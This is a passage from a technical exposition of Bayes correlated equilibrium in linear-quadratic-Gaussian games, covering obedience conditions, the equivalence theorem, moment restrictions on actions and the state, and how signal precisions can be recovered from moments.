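E[u(a, A, θ) | a] ≥ E[u(a′, A, θ) | a]

for every recommended action a and every alternative a′, and the distribution of θ must again equal the prior. With quadratic payoffs, obedience becomes

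a = rE[A | a] + sE[θ | a] + k.

The obedience condition is the best-response rule with the recommended action in place of the signals. When the recommended actions and the state are jointly normal, it reduces to conditions on their means, variances and covariances.

A mediator can produce such a distribution by drawing A according to the state and recommending aᵢ = A + ηᵢ to player i, where the noise ηᵢ is independent across players. The average recommendation is then A, but each player learns A only imprecisely. Miyashita and Ui (2024), in *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games*, show when the order of averaging over players and taking conditional expectations can be swapped. For games with finitely many actions, Koessler and colleagues avoid averaging independent noise by tracking only the share of players taking each action.

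### The equivalence theorem

A joint distribution of actions and state is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if and only if it arises in a Bayes Nash equilibrium under some information structure. Bergemann and Morris prove this for finite games.

Start with any information structure and any equilibrium. Let π(t | θ) be the probability that players receive the signals t = (t₁, …, t_I) in state θ, and let bᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ) be the probability that player i plays aᵢ after seeing tᵢ. If player i plays aᵢ at tᵢ, no alternative aᵢ′ can do better there:

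Σ ψ(θ) π(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ | θ) b₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where b₋ᵢ is the product of the other players' probabilities and the sum runs over θ, t₋ᵢ and a₋ᵢ. Multiply this by bᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ) and add up over all the signals tᵢ that player i might have seen. The weight in front of the bracket becomes ψ(θ)σ(a | θ), with

σ(a | θ) = Σ π(t | θ) b₁(a₁ | t₁) ⋯ b_I(a_I | t_I),

where this sum runs over t. Here σ(a | θ) is the probability that the players end up at profile a in state θ, and the inequality is now the obedience condition for σ. In words, a player who has no better action at any of the signals leading to aᵢ has no action that is better on average across those signals. Erasing the signal only takes away the player's chance to choose a different deviation for each one.

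For the converse, start with any obedient rule σ. Let each player's signal be the recommended action, and let π be σ. Because σ is obedient, following the recommendation is a best response for each player when the others follow theirs. Following the recommendations is therefore a Bayes Nash equilibrium, and its outcome is σ.

The argument for the LQG game is the same. If t is everything a player knows, the equilibrium action satisfies a = rE[A | t] + sE[θ | t] + k. Averaging both sides over all the signals that lead to the same action gives a = rE[A | a] + sE[θ | a] + k, by the law of iterated expectations. The running example shows the averaging at work for players who choose 0.8:

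| What the player knows | E[θ] | E[A] | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, y = 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| x = 0, y = 2 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| x = 4, y = 0 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Only the recommendation 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

These players disagree about the state and about the crowd, but the differences cancel, so each player's best response is 0.8. A player who knows only the recommendation holds an average of their beliefs, so 0.8 is that player's best response too.

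### One calculation for every information structure

The theorem replaces infinitely many games with one set of inequalities. The inequalities are linear in the probabilities σ(a | θ), so linear programming gives the largest or smallest value of any expected quantity.

In the investment game even this is unnecessary. Let p_G and p_B be the probabilities that a given firm invests in the good and the bad state, and let q_G and q_B be the probabilities that both do. A firm obeys the recommendation to invest if

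0.9p_G − p_B − 0.1(q_G + q_B) ≥ 0,

and whenever this holds, a firm also obeys the recommendation to stay out. Investment in the bad state is highest when both firms always invest in the good one, which leaves p_B + 0.1q_B ≤ 0.8. If each firm invests more than half the time, both must sometimes invest at once, so q_B is at least 2p_B − 1. Together these conditions give p_B ≤ 0.75. No information, public or private, can make the two firms invest in the bad state more than 75% of the time on average. It is enough to check rules that treat the firms alike, because averaging any other rule with its mirror image gives one that does.

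Bergemann and Morris's table for this problem would give 0.8 instead of 0.75 because it omits the lower limit on q_B. With these payoffs, the table assigns a probability of −0.6 to neither firm investing in the bad state.

### Other equilibria with the same recommendations

The theorem guarantees that obeying is an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, studies all the equilibria that can arise when someone designs the players' information. He proves that in games of incomplete information, the designer can safely consider recommendations alone only if she assumes that the players will choose her preferred equilibrium.

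In his simplest example, each of two players has a target action, and one of them, without knowing it, has a reason to choose the target whatever the other does. The other wants to choose the target if the first player does and to miss it otherwise. If both know only their targets, each averages over the two roles and wants to do what the other does, so there is a second equilibrium in which both miss. Revealing the roles removes this equilibrium, because the player with the independent reason chooses the target and the other follows.

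This problem does not arise in the LQG games considered here, because their equilibrium is unique even when the signals are the recommendations. Players who receive obedient recommendations will therefore follow them.

### A mediator who knows what no player knows

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 for games in which everyone knows the payoffs. His mediator also makes private recommendations, but they only coordinate the players, because there is no state to reveal. If a game has only one possible state, Bayes correlated equilibrium and correlated equilibrium coincide. Aumann showed in 1987 that players who maximise their expected payoffs and have a common prior must play a correlated equilibrium (recounted in Forges 2023, *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*).

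Aumann's mediator would change nothing in an LQG game. Bergemann and Morris note that the correlated equilibrium is unique if θ is known and r < 1, and they credit Abraham Neyman with an elegant proof. The same is true if neither the players nor the mediator know anything about θ beyond the prior, and everybody then plays the same fixed action as without any signals. Actions can therefore vary only if the players or the mediator have information about the state.

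Extending Aumann's idea to players with information of their own raises the question of what the mediator knows. Forges (1993), in *Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*, compared several answers, and a mistake in that paper led her to re-examine some of them in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006). Bergemann and Morris restate her definitions in terms of two kinds of condition, on what the recommendations can depend on and on what players must be willing to do:

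- In a Bayesian solution, the mediator knows every player's signal, and players need only be willing to obey.
- In a communication equilibrium, the mediator has to ask for the signals, so players must also be willing to report them truthfully.
- In a strategic form correlated equilibrium, the mediator cannot ask, and recommends a full plan with an action for each signal the player might have.
- In a belief-invariant Bayesian solution, the mediator knows the signals, but a recommendation must not teach a player anything new about the state or the others' signals.
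- An agent normal form correlated equilibrium adds the requirement that the mediator draw the recommendations for all possible signals without knowing which ones the players have.

In all of these, the mediator can only rearrange information the players already hold between them. The mediator in a Bayes correlated equilibrium can also use the state itself, which the players might not be able to work out even by pooling everything they know. This makes the concept weaker than the weakest on Forges's list, the Bayesian solution, so it allows more outcomes.

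The mediator knows θ even if nobody in the economy does. Bergemann and Morris concede that this assumption "seems contrived" as a starting point for a solution concept. They defend it because it yields exactly the outcomes that can arise under some information structure, whereas a less knowledgeable mediator would miss some of them. For example, a mediator who knew only the prior could not reproduce the equilibrium in which all players see just the public signal y and play y/2, because these actions vary with θ.

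The mediator's recommendations have to depend on the state, but nobody, including the mediator, has to know it. Bergemann and Morris compare this to a doctor who chooses a diagnostic test without knowing the patient's condition, although the result will depend on that condition. Sales figures and surveys depend on demand in the same way, and the mediator represents all such sources combined. Sometimes a government or a trade association does choose what players learn, but the theorem holds whether or not anyone does.

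### What the concept keeps fixed and what it gives up

Bayes correlated equilibrium drops assumptions about signals but keeps others, most importantly the common prior. All players start from the same probabilities for the state and agree on how signals arise from it, so their beliefs differ only because they have seen different signals. The proof depends on this, since it uses one distribution σ to judge every player's incentives. In the running example, if all players received no signals and believed that the mean of θ was 1 when it was really 0, they would all play 1. No Bayes correlated equilibrium of the original game has that outcome, because averaging the obedience condition under the true prior gives a mean action of 0. Bergemann and Morris acknowledge that the common prior is restrictive, although their approach is permissive about information.

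The analyst must also know the payoffs, which here means r, s and k. Players must best-respond and, in the equilibria the theorem covers, correctly anticipate how others use their signals. Habit, miscalculation and rules of thumb can therefore produce outcomes outside the set. Everyone must also act once and at the same time. *Information design in multi-stage games* extends the equivalence to games with several stages, in which the mediator makes new recommendations at each stage.

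Because the analyst no longer specifies the signals, the result is a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction. The variances of 0, ½, 0.56 and 1 found so far in the running example all belong to Bayes correlated equilibria of the same basic game, and the concept provides no basis for ranking them by likelihood. If the analyst knows that players have at least certain information, obedience must also hold given that information, which shrinks the set.

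Even without such knowledge, the set excludes many outcomes. Suppose everybody in the running example plays 2θ. A player who receives the recommendation a can infer that θ = a/2 and that the average action is a, so the best response is ½a + ½(a/2) = 0.75a. Unless a is zero, the player would not follow the recommendation, so no information structure can lead the population to play 2θ.

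## Deriving the restrictions on means, variances and covariances

The case against 2θ took a single pattern of behaviour and showed that players would not follow it. To find every pattern that some information could produce, an analyst has to turn obedience,

a = rE[A | a] + sE[θ | a] + k for every recommended action a,

into conditions on the joint distribution as a whole. With normal distributions these are conditions on means, variances and covariances, which statisticians call moments, hence the name moment restrictions.

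Nine numbers completely describe a joint normal distribution of an individual action a, the average action A and the state θ, namely three means, three variances and three covariances. The prior gives the mean and variance of θ. Symmetry and the size of the population remove three more, which leaves the mean action μa and the variances and covariance v, w and c.

### Covariances in a continuum

Take two different players i and j. In a symmetric distribution, the covariance between their actions is the same for every such pair, and each action has the same covariance c with the state. The covariance of one action with an average is the average of the covariances, so

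Cov(aᵢ, A) = ∫ Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) dj = Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ).

The player's own term, where j = i and the covariance is v, has no weight because one player is a single point in the interval, whereas with a hundred players it would have a weight of 1/100. Averaging over i as well gives Var(A) = Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ). So w is the variance of the average action, the covariance of one action with the average, and the covariance between two players' actions. Similarly, Cov(A, θ) = c. Miyashita and Ui show that these equalities follow directly from the definition of the Pettis integral.

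The deviation of a player's action from the average, a − A, has covariance w − w = 0 with A and covariance c − c = 0 with θ. Its variance is v − 2w + w = v − w, the dispersion. Since all the variables are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence, so every action is the sum of the average action and a personal error that is independent of the average and the state.

### The mean action

Averaging the obedience condition over all recommendations removes the conditioning, by the law of iterated expectations, and leaves

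E[a] = rE[A] + sμθ + k.

Individual and average actions have the same mean, so

μa = (k + sμθ)/(1 − r).

This mean action is what everybody would play if they knew that θ equaled its prior mean. The equilibrium with a private and a public signal had this mean for any precisions, and the same result now holds for any information structure. Information leads players to choose higher actions in some states and lower actions in others, but since they share a correct prior, their expectations are right on average and the changes cancel. If demand averages 12 in the untaxed market with price θ − A, firms produce 6 on average whether they know everything about demand or nothing.

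A government therefore cannot raise average output by publishing better forecasts, but it can by changing the tax rate, which alters r and s. Miyashita and Ui (2025) obtain the same result in *LQG Information Design* for finitely many players with unequal payoffs.

### The variance equation, by multiplication

Subtracting the equation for the mean from the obedience condition gives

a − μa = rE[A − μa | a] + sE[θ − μθ | a].

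Multiply both sides by a − μa. A player who hears a knows this number, so it can go inside the conditional expectations:

(a − μa)² = rE[(a − μa)(A − μa) | a] + sE[(a − μa)(θ − μθ) | a].

Averaging over all recommendations turns the left-hand side into the variance of a and the two expectations into covariances. The result is v = r Cov(a, A) + s Cov(a, θ), or

v = rw + sc.

The equation holds in the running example, since ½ × 0.52 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.56. For the population that plays 2θ, v and w are both 4 and c is 2, so the equation fails because the right-hand side is 3 rather than 4.

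One can read the equation as a fact about forecasting. Each player would like to play T = rA + sθ + k but does not know T, and obedience means that the action is the player's best forecast of T given the recommendation. A best forecast is uncorrelated with its error, since otherwise the player could use the correlation to improve the forecast. The covariance of a with T, which is rw + sc, must therefore equal the variance of a. In the running example, the variance of T is 0.68, the sum of the action's variance, 0.56, and the error's variance, 0.12.

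The argument uses only the law of iterated expectations. As Miyashita points out, the restrictions on the mean and the variance therefore hold in any equilibrium of a game with quadratic payoffs, even if the strategies are nonlinear or the signals are not normal.

### The same equation, by matching slopes

Bergemann and Morris take a different route, which does use normality. Under a joint normal distribution the conditional expectations are straight lines in a:

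E[A | a] = μa + (w/v)(a − μa),

E[θ | a] = μθ + (c/v)(a − μa).

Put these into the obedience condition. If the recommendation rises by one unit, the left-hand side rises by one, so the best response on the right must rise by one as well:

1 = rw/v + sc/v.

Multiplying by v gives v = rw + sc again. In the running example, a player who receives a recommendation one unit higher expects the average action to be 13/14 higher and the state to be 15/14 higher. These increases, each weighted by one half, sum to the one-unit increase in the recommendation.

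Two lines coincide if they have the same slope and meet at one point. Once the slopes are equal, it is enough to check obedience at a = μa, where it requires μa = rμa + sμθ + k. This is the equation for the mean. For normal distributions, the two equations are therefore equivalent to obedience at every possible recommendation. Multiplying and averaging does not show this, because a condition that holds on average may fail for particular recommendations.

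Dividing by standard deviations puts the equation in terms of correlations. Write σa for the standard deviation of an individual action, so that v = σa², w = ρaa'σa² and c = ρaθσaσθ. As long as actions vary at all, v = rw + sc becomes

σa = sρaθσθ/(1 − rρaa').

The numerator is the standard deviation that actions would have if r were 0, so that players faced separate decision problems. The denominator accounts for feedback between players. Under complete information, ρaa' = 1 and feedback has its full effect, a factor of 1/(1 − r). When actions are less correlated, a player who raises their action has less reason to think that others have done the same, so the feedback is weaker.

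### Where the inequalities come from

Not every triple of numbers that satisfies v = rw + sc can be the moments of real random variables. For example, variances cannot be negative, and no correlation can exceed 1 in absolute value. The general requirement is that the covariance matrix be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the variables has a negative variance. For θ, A and a, the matrix is

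| | θ | A | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | σθ² | c | c |
| A | c | w | w |
| a | c | w | v |

The requirement becomes simple if the personal deviation a − A takes the place of a. The deviation is uncorrelated with θ and with A, so any weighted sum splits into one part that depends on θ and A and another that depends only on the deviation. Two conditions are then necessary and sufficient:

- v − w ≥ 0, because this is the variance of the deviation.
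- c² ≤ wσθ², because the correlation between A and θ lies between −1 and 1.

The second condition also guarantees that w is not negative. Dividing the first by v gives ρaa' ≤ 1, and dividing the second by vσθ² gives ρaθ² ≤ ρaa'. Together they read

ρaθ² ≤ ρaa' ≤ 1.

If every player's action follows the state, any two players' actions must be correlated with each other, which is why ρaa' has a lower limit. If the state is all they have in common, their correlation is exactly ρaθ × ρaθ. Shared errors can raise it. Lowering it would require each player's errors to be negatively correlated with everyone else's, which is impossible with a continuum of players because the average error would have a negative variance. With finitely many players, a mild negative correlation between errors is possible.

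The sign of c comes from combining these conditions with obedience. Since v ≥ w, the equation v = rw + sc implies that sc ≥ (1 − r)w. The right-hand side cannot be negative when r < 1, so

sρaθ ≥ 0.

Actions move with the state if players want a higher action in a higher state, and against it if they want a lower action in a higher state. Strategic interaction cannot reverse this direction.

It also follows that actions can vary only if they are correlated with the state. If c = 0, then (1 − r)w ≤ 0, so w = 0 and therefore v = rw + sc = 0. For example, suppose that all firms see the same coin toss, which is unrelated to demand. If every firm expanded by one unit after heads, a firm's best response would be to expand by half a unit when r = ½ and to contract when r = −1. Obedience therefore requires every firm to ignore the coin.

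### The complete set

These conditions are also sufficient. In Proposition 1 of their 2013 paper, Bergemann and Morris prove that a joint normal distribution of a, A and θ that agrees with the prior is a symmetric Bayes correlated equilibrium if and only if

- μa = (k + sμθ)/(1 − r),
- σa = sρaθσθ/(1 − rρaa'), and
- ρaθ² ≤ ρaa' and sρaθ ≥ 0.

To see why nothing more is needed, start with any v, w and c that satisfy v = rw + sc and the two inequalities. Draw θ from the prior, a common error e with variance w − c²/σθ², and an error ηᵢ for each player with variance v − w, all independent and with mean zero. The inequalities ensure that neither variance is negative. Now let

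A = μa + (c/σθ²)(θ − μθ) + e and aᵢ = A + ηᵢ.

These variables have the chosen moments, and the equations for the mean and the variance make every recommendation a best response. By the equivalence theorem, some information structure produces this distribution. In the running example, e corresponds to the public noise and ηᵢ to the private noise.

The interaction parameter r does not appear in the inequalities, and s appears only through its sign. Any pair of correlations that is possible in one of these games is therefore possible in every other game with the same sign of s, even if actions are complements in one game and substitutes in the other. The running example has ρaa' = 13/14 and ρaθ² = 9/14. The same two correlations occur under suitable information in the untaxed market, where r = −1, s = 1 and the state again has variance 1. Only the scale differs, with an individual action having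 variance 0.17 instead of 0.56. Even exact knowledge of the two correlations is therefore not enough to determine whether players want to do what others do or avoid it.

The set is the triangle below the 45-degree line when ρaa' is on the horizontal axis and ρaθ² is on the vertical one. It is the same for every r, which makes games easier to compare, but it is misleading when information is poor. In the running example, a public signal of precision 0.01 and no private signal gives ρaa' = 1 and ρaθ² = 0.01. A private signal of the same precision and no public signal gives about 0.01 for both. These points lie near opposite ends of the bottom edge, yet in both cases players hardly react to their signals, and the variance of their actions is below 0.01. As the signal's precision falls to zero, everyone's action approaches μa in both cases.

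### The set in terms of c and w

Covariances avoid this problem. Since v = rw + sc, the numbers c and w determine v, and a point in the plane of c and w describes the whole distribution. Substituting for v in v ≥ w gives (1 − r)w ≤ sc, so the two inequalities become

c²/σθ² ≤ w ≤ sc/(1 − r).

The possible outcomes are the points (c, w) that lie on or above a parabola and on or below a straight line. The parabola and the line meet at the origin and at c = sσθ²/(1 − r), w = s²σθ²/(1 − r)². If s is negative, the region is reflected so that c is negative.

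On the line, v = w, so there is no dispersion and all players take the same action. This happens when they have only public information. Players who all see the same signal y play a = (k + sE[θ | y])/(1 − r). Let z be the variance of E[θ | y], which is the part of the variance of θ that the signal explains. Then

c = sz/(1 − r) and w = s²z/(1 − r)²,

and so w = sc/(1 − r). As z rises from 0 to σθ², the point moves along the line from one end to the other. Miyashita and Ui use the same formulas but describe z as the variance that remains after the signal. Their formulas are correct only if z is the variance explained.

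On the parabola, w = c²/σθ², so the common error e has no variance and the average action is an exact linear function of the state. This happens when players have only private signals whose errors are independent given θ. Let φ = τx/(τx + τθ) be the share of the variance of θ that such a signal explains. Setting τy = 0 in the equilibrium formulas gives a weight of sφ/(1 − rφ) on the signal, and hence

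c = sφσθ²/(1 − rφ) and w = s²φ²σθ²/(1 − rφ)².

Both correlations, ρaa' and ρaθ², are equal to φ on this curve, so it corresponds to the diagonal of the triangle.

The two corners correspond to no information, where c and w are both 0, and full information, where everyone plays the complete-information action. Every pair of signals with positive, finite precisions τx and τy gives a point strictly between the line and the curve, because the public noise keeps w above the curve and the private noise keeps it below the line.

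In the running example s/(1 − r) and σθ² are both 1, so the restrictions are simply c² ≤ w ≤ c. The equilibrium with both signals has c = 0.6, which allows any w between 0.36 and 0.6, and its actual value is 0.52. Other information structures with the same c reach the two limits:

| Signals | c | w | v | v − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private only, with precision 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Private and public, each with precision 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
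| Public only, with precision 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

In all three populations, a one-unit rise in the state raises the average action by 0.6. The populations differ in the effect of signal errors, which make actions vary across players if signals are private and move the average action if signals are public.

In any beauty contest s = 1 − r, so v = rw + (1 − r)c. The variance of an action is then an average of w and c, weighted by the weights that players give to the crowd and to the state, so it must lie between w and c, as 0.56 lies between 0.52 and 0.60.

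### How volatile the average action can be

The quantities w, v and v − w are all linear in c and w, and the region is convex, so it is easy to find their largest values and those of other objectives that depend on the same moments. The smallest value of w, v and v − w is zero in each case, because players may have no information.

The bound on volatility comes from combining the two sides of the region. Squaring w ≤ sc/(1 − r) and then replacing c² by wσθ², which is at least as large, gives

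w² ≤ s²c²/(1 − r)² ≤ s²wσθ²/(1 − r)².

Dividing by w leaves

w ≤ s²σθ²/(1 − r)².

The bound is the volatility under full information. Whatever the value of r, no information structure can make the average action vary more than it would if everybody knew the state. Public noise adds to the volatility of the average action, but it also makes players respond less strongly to their signals, which always reduces volatility by more than the noise adds.

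The same region limits the volatility that shared errors can cause. Their contribution is w − c²/σθ², the height of a point above the parabola. For a given c, it is largest on the line, where it equals sc/(1 − r) − c²/σθ². This is highest halfway along the line, at c = sσθ²/(2(1 − r)), where it equals a quarter of full-information volatility. In the running example, a public signal of precision 1 with no private signal reaches this limit, because the state and the noise each contribute ¼ to the variance of ½.

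The bound on volatility relies on all players caring about the same state. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris find in *Information and volatility* that if each player also faces an individual shock, the bound is higher and rises linearly with the variance of these shocks.

### How much actions can differ across players

Using v = rw + sc, dispersion is

v − w = sc − (1 − r)w.

For a given c it is largest when w is as small as possible, which is on the curve of private information. Substituting w = c²/σθ² gives

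v − w = sc − (1 − r)c²/σθ².

The derivative with respect to c is zero at c = sσθ²/(2(1 − r)), where the average action responds to the state half as strongly as under full information. The largest possible dispersion is therefore

s²σθ²/(4(1 − r)).

To find the correlations at this point, set c = sφσθ²/(1 − rφ) equal to sσθ²/(2(1 − r)) and solve for φ. The result is

ρaa' = ρaθ² = 1/(2 − r).

In the running example, the correlations are 2/3 and the maximum dispersion is 0.125. Players reach this maximum with a private signal x of precision 2 and no public signal. They choose x/2, so the individual action has variance 0.375 and the average action has variance 0.25. Adding a public signal of precision 1 halves the maximum dispersion that private signals can cause to 0.0625, which is reached when the private signal has precision τx = 4.

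Dispersion peaks at an intermediate level of information because players act alike at both extremes. If they know nothing, they all play μa, and if they all know the state, they all play the same function of it. In between, players respond to noisy signals that differ from one player to another, so their actions differ too.

In a beauty contest with a state of variance 1, stronger complementarity lowers the upper bound on dispersion but not the one on volatility. The bound on volatility is 1 for every r, since players who know the state always play it. The bound on dispersion is (1 − r)/4, which falls from 0.25 at r = 0 to 0.025 at r = 0.9, because players who care mostly about matching the average action stay close to it under any information.

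### The variance of an individual action

By the formula σa = sρaθσθ/(1 − rρaa'), an action varies more when it is more correlated with the state. The effect of ρaa' depends on the sign of r. Suppose that ρaθ² stays at 9/14 while ρaa' rises from 9/14, its lowest possible value, to 1. With r = s = ½, the variance of an action rises from 0.35 to 0.64, because each player wants to raise its action when it expects the others to raise theirs. In the market with r = −1 and s = 1, the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.16, because each firm wants to lower its action when it expects the others to raise theirs.

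With complements, both terms in v = rw + sc are therefore largest under full information, and the bound on v is the same as the bound on w. With substitutes the first term is negative, and the variance is largest when w is as small as c allows. On the curve of private information,

v = sc + rc²/σθ²,

which reaches its maximum at c = −sσθ²/(2r). This point belongs to the region only if r is −1 or lower. For r between −1 and 0, v still increases with c all the way to the corner, so full information gives the largest variance. For r below −1, the peak lies before the corner, at

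ρaa' = ρaθ² = −1/r, where v = −s²σθ²/(4r).

Suppose the market price is θ − 3A, so that r = −3 and s = 1, and θ has variance 1. If firms know demand exactly, each produces θ/4, which has variance 0.0625. If each firm has only a private signal x of precision ½, it produces x/6, which has variance 0.083. Individual output varies by a third more than under full information, although the firms know much less, because a firm with a high signal does not expect most of its rivals to have signals as high. The variance of total output, w, is only 0.028, compared with 0.0625 under full information.

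The largest possible values for the games used here are:

| Largest possible value, with σθ² = 1 | r = ½, s = ½ | r = −1, s = 1 | r = −3, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility, w | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Dispersion, v − w | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Individual variance, v | 1 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

Each limit is exact because some information structure attains it, but no single structure attains all three. For instance, dispersion is zero when volatility is at its highest.

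### What an analyst can predict from the payoffs

An analyst who knows the payoffs and the prior, but not what players know, can predict only the mean action exactly. The analyst can also predict the direction in which actions move with the state, if they move at all, and can put upper limits on v, w and v − w, but no positive lower limits. The only restrictions on how closely actions correlate with the state and with one another are the sign of ρaθ and the condition ρaθ² ≤ ρaa'.

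The tax example gives an exact prediction for average output but only an upper limit on the volatility of total output. When the government takes half the price, average output falls from μθ/2 to μθ/3, whatever firms know before or after the tax. The upper limit on volatility falls from σθ²/4 to σθ²/9, but volatility itself would rise if firms knew little about demand before the tax and learned a great deal afterwards.

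The restrictions are more informative when the analyst has some data. Anyone who knows the payoffs and two of the three moments can calculate the third from v = rw + sc. Even one moment narrows the others considerably. Suppose that an analyst of the running example knows from a long record of the average action that its variance w is 0.52, but has no data on individuals or on the state. Since c² ≤ w ≤ c, the covariance c must lie between 0.52 and 0.72. The variance v of an individual action is then between 0.52 and 0.62, and dispersion is at most 0.10. Without the record, the analyst would know only that c and v lie between 0 and 1.

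## Recovering the information behind a distribution, and using partial knowledge of it

An analyst can use the moment restrictions to find which distributions of actions and state are possible, but not what players might know when one of them occurs. The equivalence theorem gives only a formal answer, since it treats the recommended actions as the signals, while economists usually think of information as forecasts, news and private experience. Bergemann and Morris show that one private and one public signal of the usual kind can produce any of the possible distributions. An analyst who knows part of what the players know can use the same calculation to find which distributions this knowledge rules out.

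### Working back from moments to precisions

Let m = s/(τ − rτx). The equilibrium weights on the two signals are αx = mτx and αy = mτy/(1 − r). Private noise therefore contributes αx²/τx = m²τx to the variance of an action, and public noise contributes αy²/τy = m²τy/(1 − r)².

An analyst can calculate both contributions from the moments, as v − w for private noise and w − c²/σθ² for public noise. Therefore

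τx = (v − w)/m² and τy = (1 − r)²(w − c²/σθ²)/m².

The moments also determine m. Since c = (αx + αy)σθ², the formula for the muted response to the state gives

m = sσθ² − (1 − r)c.

The quantity m equals sσθ² when players have no information and 0 when they know the state. In the running example, m = ½ − ½ × 0.6 = 0.2, dispersion is 0.04, and the public noise contributes 0.52 − 0.36 = 0.16. The formulas give τx = 0.04/0.04 = 1 and τy = ¼ × 0.16/0.04 = 1, which are the example's original precisions.

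Bergemann and Morris state the result in terms of correlations, as Proposition 6 of their 2013 paper. With K = (1 − ρaa') + (1 − r)(ρaa' − ρaθ²), it reads

τx = (1 − ρaa')ρaθ²/(K²σθ²),

τy = (1 − r)²(ρaa' − ρaθ²)ρaθ²/(K²σθ²).

For ρaa' = 13/14 and ρaθ² = 9/14, K = 1/14 + ½ × 4/14 = 3/14. The first formula gives (1/14 × 9/14)/(9/196) = 1, and the second gives ¼ × (4/14 × 9/14)/(9/196) = 1.

The state sensitivity s does not appear in these formulas, but r does. The same two correlations therefore point to different information in different games:

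| r | τx | τy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.11 | 1.78 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| ½ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.59 | 0.18 |

In every row, public noise contributes four times as much to the variance of an action as private noise does. When r is high, players give private signals little weight, so these signals must be much more precise than the public one to contribute even a quarter as much noise. An analyst who mistakes a market with r = −1 for a game without interaction would overestimate the precision of firms' private information by a factor of more than three.

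The recovered precisions can also be sensitive to small errors in the data. If the analyst of the running example measures c as 0.62 instead of 0.60, with w still 0.52, the formulas give τx = 1.39 and τy = 0.94. The sensitivity grows as players approach full information, because the denominator contains m², which goes to zero.

### Why two signals are enough

Every action in the set combines a response to the state, a shared error that a public signal can supply, and a personal error that a private signal can supply. Two precisions are enough to set the sizes of all three parts, because obedience leaves only two of the moments v, w and c free. Even if a player has ten sources of information, some pair of signals x and y gives the same joint distribution of actions and state.

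Bergemann and Morris conclude that Bayes correlated equilibria match one to one with the Bayes Nash equilibria of games with these two signals. Earlier authors who assumed this pair of signals therefore did not exclude any symmetric normal distribution, if they let both precisions take any value. With finitely many players, two such signals may not be enough, because private errors can then be negatively correlated.

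Miyashita and Ui prove a related result for finitely many players with unequal payoffs. Any covariances of actions and states that satisfy their version of the moment restrictions can arise from normally distributed signals. The restrictions also hold when signals are not normal, so allowing other distributions adds no new covariances.

### The edges of the set

On the right-hand edge of the triangle, where ρaa' = 1 and all information is public, the formulas give τx = 0 and τy = τθρaθ²/(1 − ρaθ²). On the diagonal, where ρaa' = ρaθ² and all information is private, they give τy = 0 and τx = τθρaθ²/(1 − ρaθ²).

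Proposition 6 covers every pair of correlations with 0 ≤ ρaa' ≤ 1 and ρaθ² ≤ ρaa', including pairs on the bottom edge such as ρaa' = ½ and ρaθ = 0. For these pairs, both formulas give a precision of zero. But players without information all play μa, and the correlation between two constants is undefined, so no information structure produces such a pair. The proposition therefore needs the added condition that ρaθ is nonzero. ρaθ must also have the same sign as s, because the formulas use only ρaθ² and give the same result for either sign.

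At the top right corner, both correlations are 1 and the formulas reduce to 0/0. Players who know the state play the same way whether they learned it from a perfect private signal or a perfect public one, so the other signal's precision has no effect on their actions and the analyst cannot recover it.

In the (c, w) plane, the whole bottom edge is the single point c = w = 0, where the formulas correctly give zero for both precisions. Every point in the region except full information corresponds to exactly one pair of finite precisions.

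### Other information with the same result

The recovered precisions are unique only among structures with one private and one public signal of this form. Suppose that each player in the running example receives a single report

z = θ + ⅔ε + ⅓εi,

where ε is an error common to all reports, εi is the player's own error, and both have variance 1. If everyone plays 0.6z, each action is 0.6θ + 0.4ε + 0.2εi, exactly as when players see x and y and play 0.2x + 0.4y. It is also an equilibrium. The variance of z is 14/9 and its covariance with another player's report is 13/9, so the best weight on it is ½/(14/9 − ½ × 13/9) = 0.6. Miyashita proves that one signal per player is always enough if the errors may be correlated across players.

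No two players in this second population see the same report, so a recovered τy of 1 is not evidence that a public signal exists. The shared error may come from overlapping sources. The players also know less about the state, because z explains 9/14 of its variance, compared with 2/3 for x and y together.

These differences have no effect on behaviour until the payoffs change. Suppose that r falls from ½ to 0 and s rises from ½ to 1, so that everyone simply plays their estimate of θ:

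| What each player sees | w before | w after | v − w before | v − w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| z | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Players who see x and y can now shift weight from the public signal to the private one, which nearly triples dispersion. Those who see only z can't separate its two errors, so dispersion barely changes. Miyashita warns that the same problem arises when a government changes a tax. The signals an analyst recovers from a distribution are one convenient example of the information that could have produced it, so they may give a wrong forecast for a different game.

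### When the analyst knows part of the players' information

An analyst often knows some of the information players have. If a statistical office publishes a demand forecast, every firm can read it, though firms may also have other sources. Let τx and τy now be the precisions of a private and a public signal that the analyst knows every player observes. Players may have additional information of any form.

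A recommendation must then be a best response given the recommendation and both signals:

a = rE[A | a, x, y] + sE[θ | a, x, y] + k.

The action must still be the player's best forecast of T = rA + sθ + k, but the error T − a must now be uncorrelated with x and y as well as with a. The condition on a again gives v = rw + sc.

The other two conditions restrict how actions covary with the noise in the known signals. Let εi be the noise in player i's private signal and ε the noise in the public one. The condition on x requires

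c + Cov(a, εi) = rc + sσθ²,

because one player's private noise has no covariance with the average action. The public noise does move the average action, so the condition on y requires

c + Cov(a, ε) = r[c + Cov(a, ε)] + sσθ².

Solving both equations gives

Cov(a, εi) = m and Cov(a, ε) = m/(1 − r),

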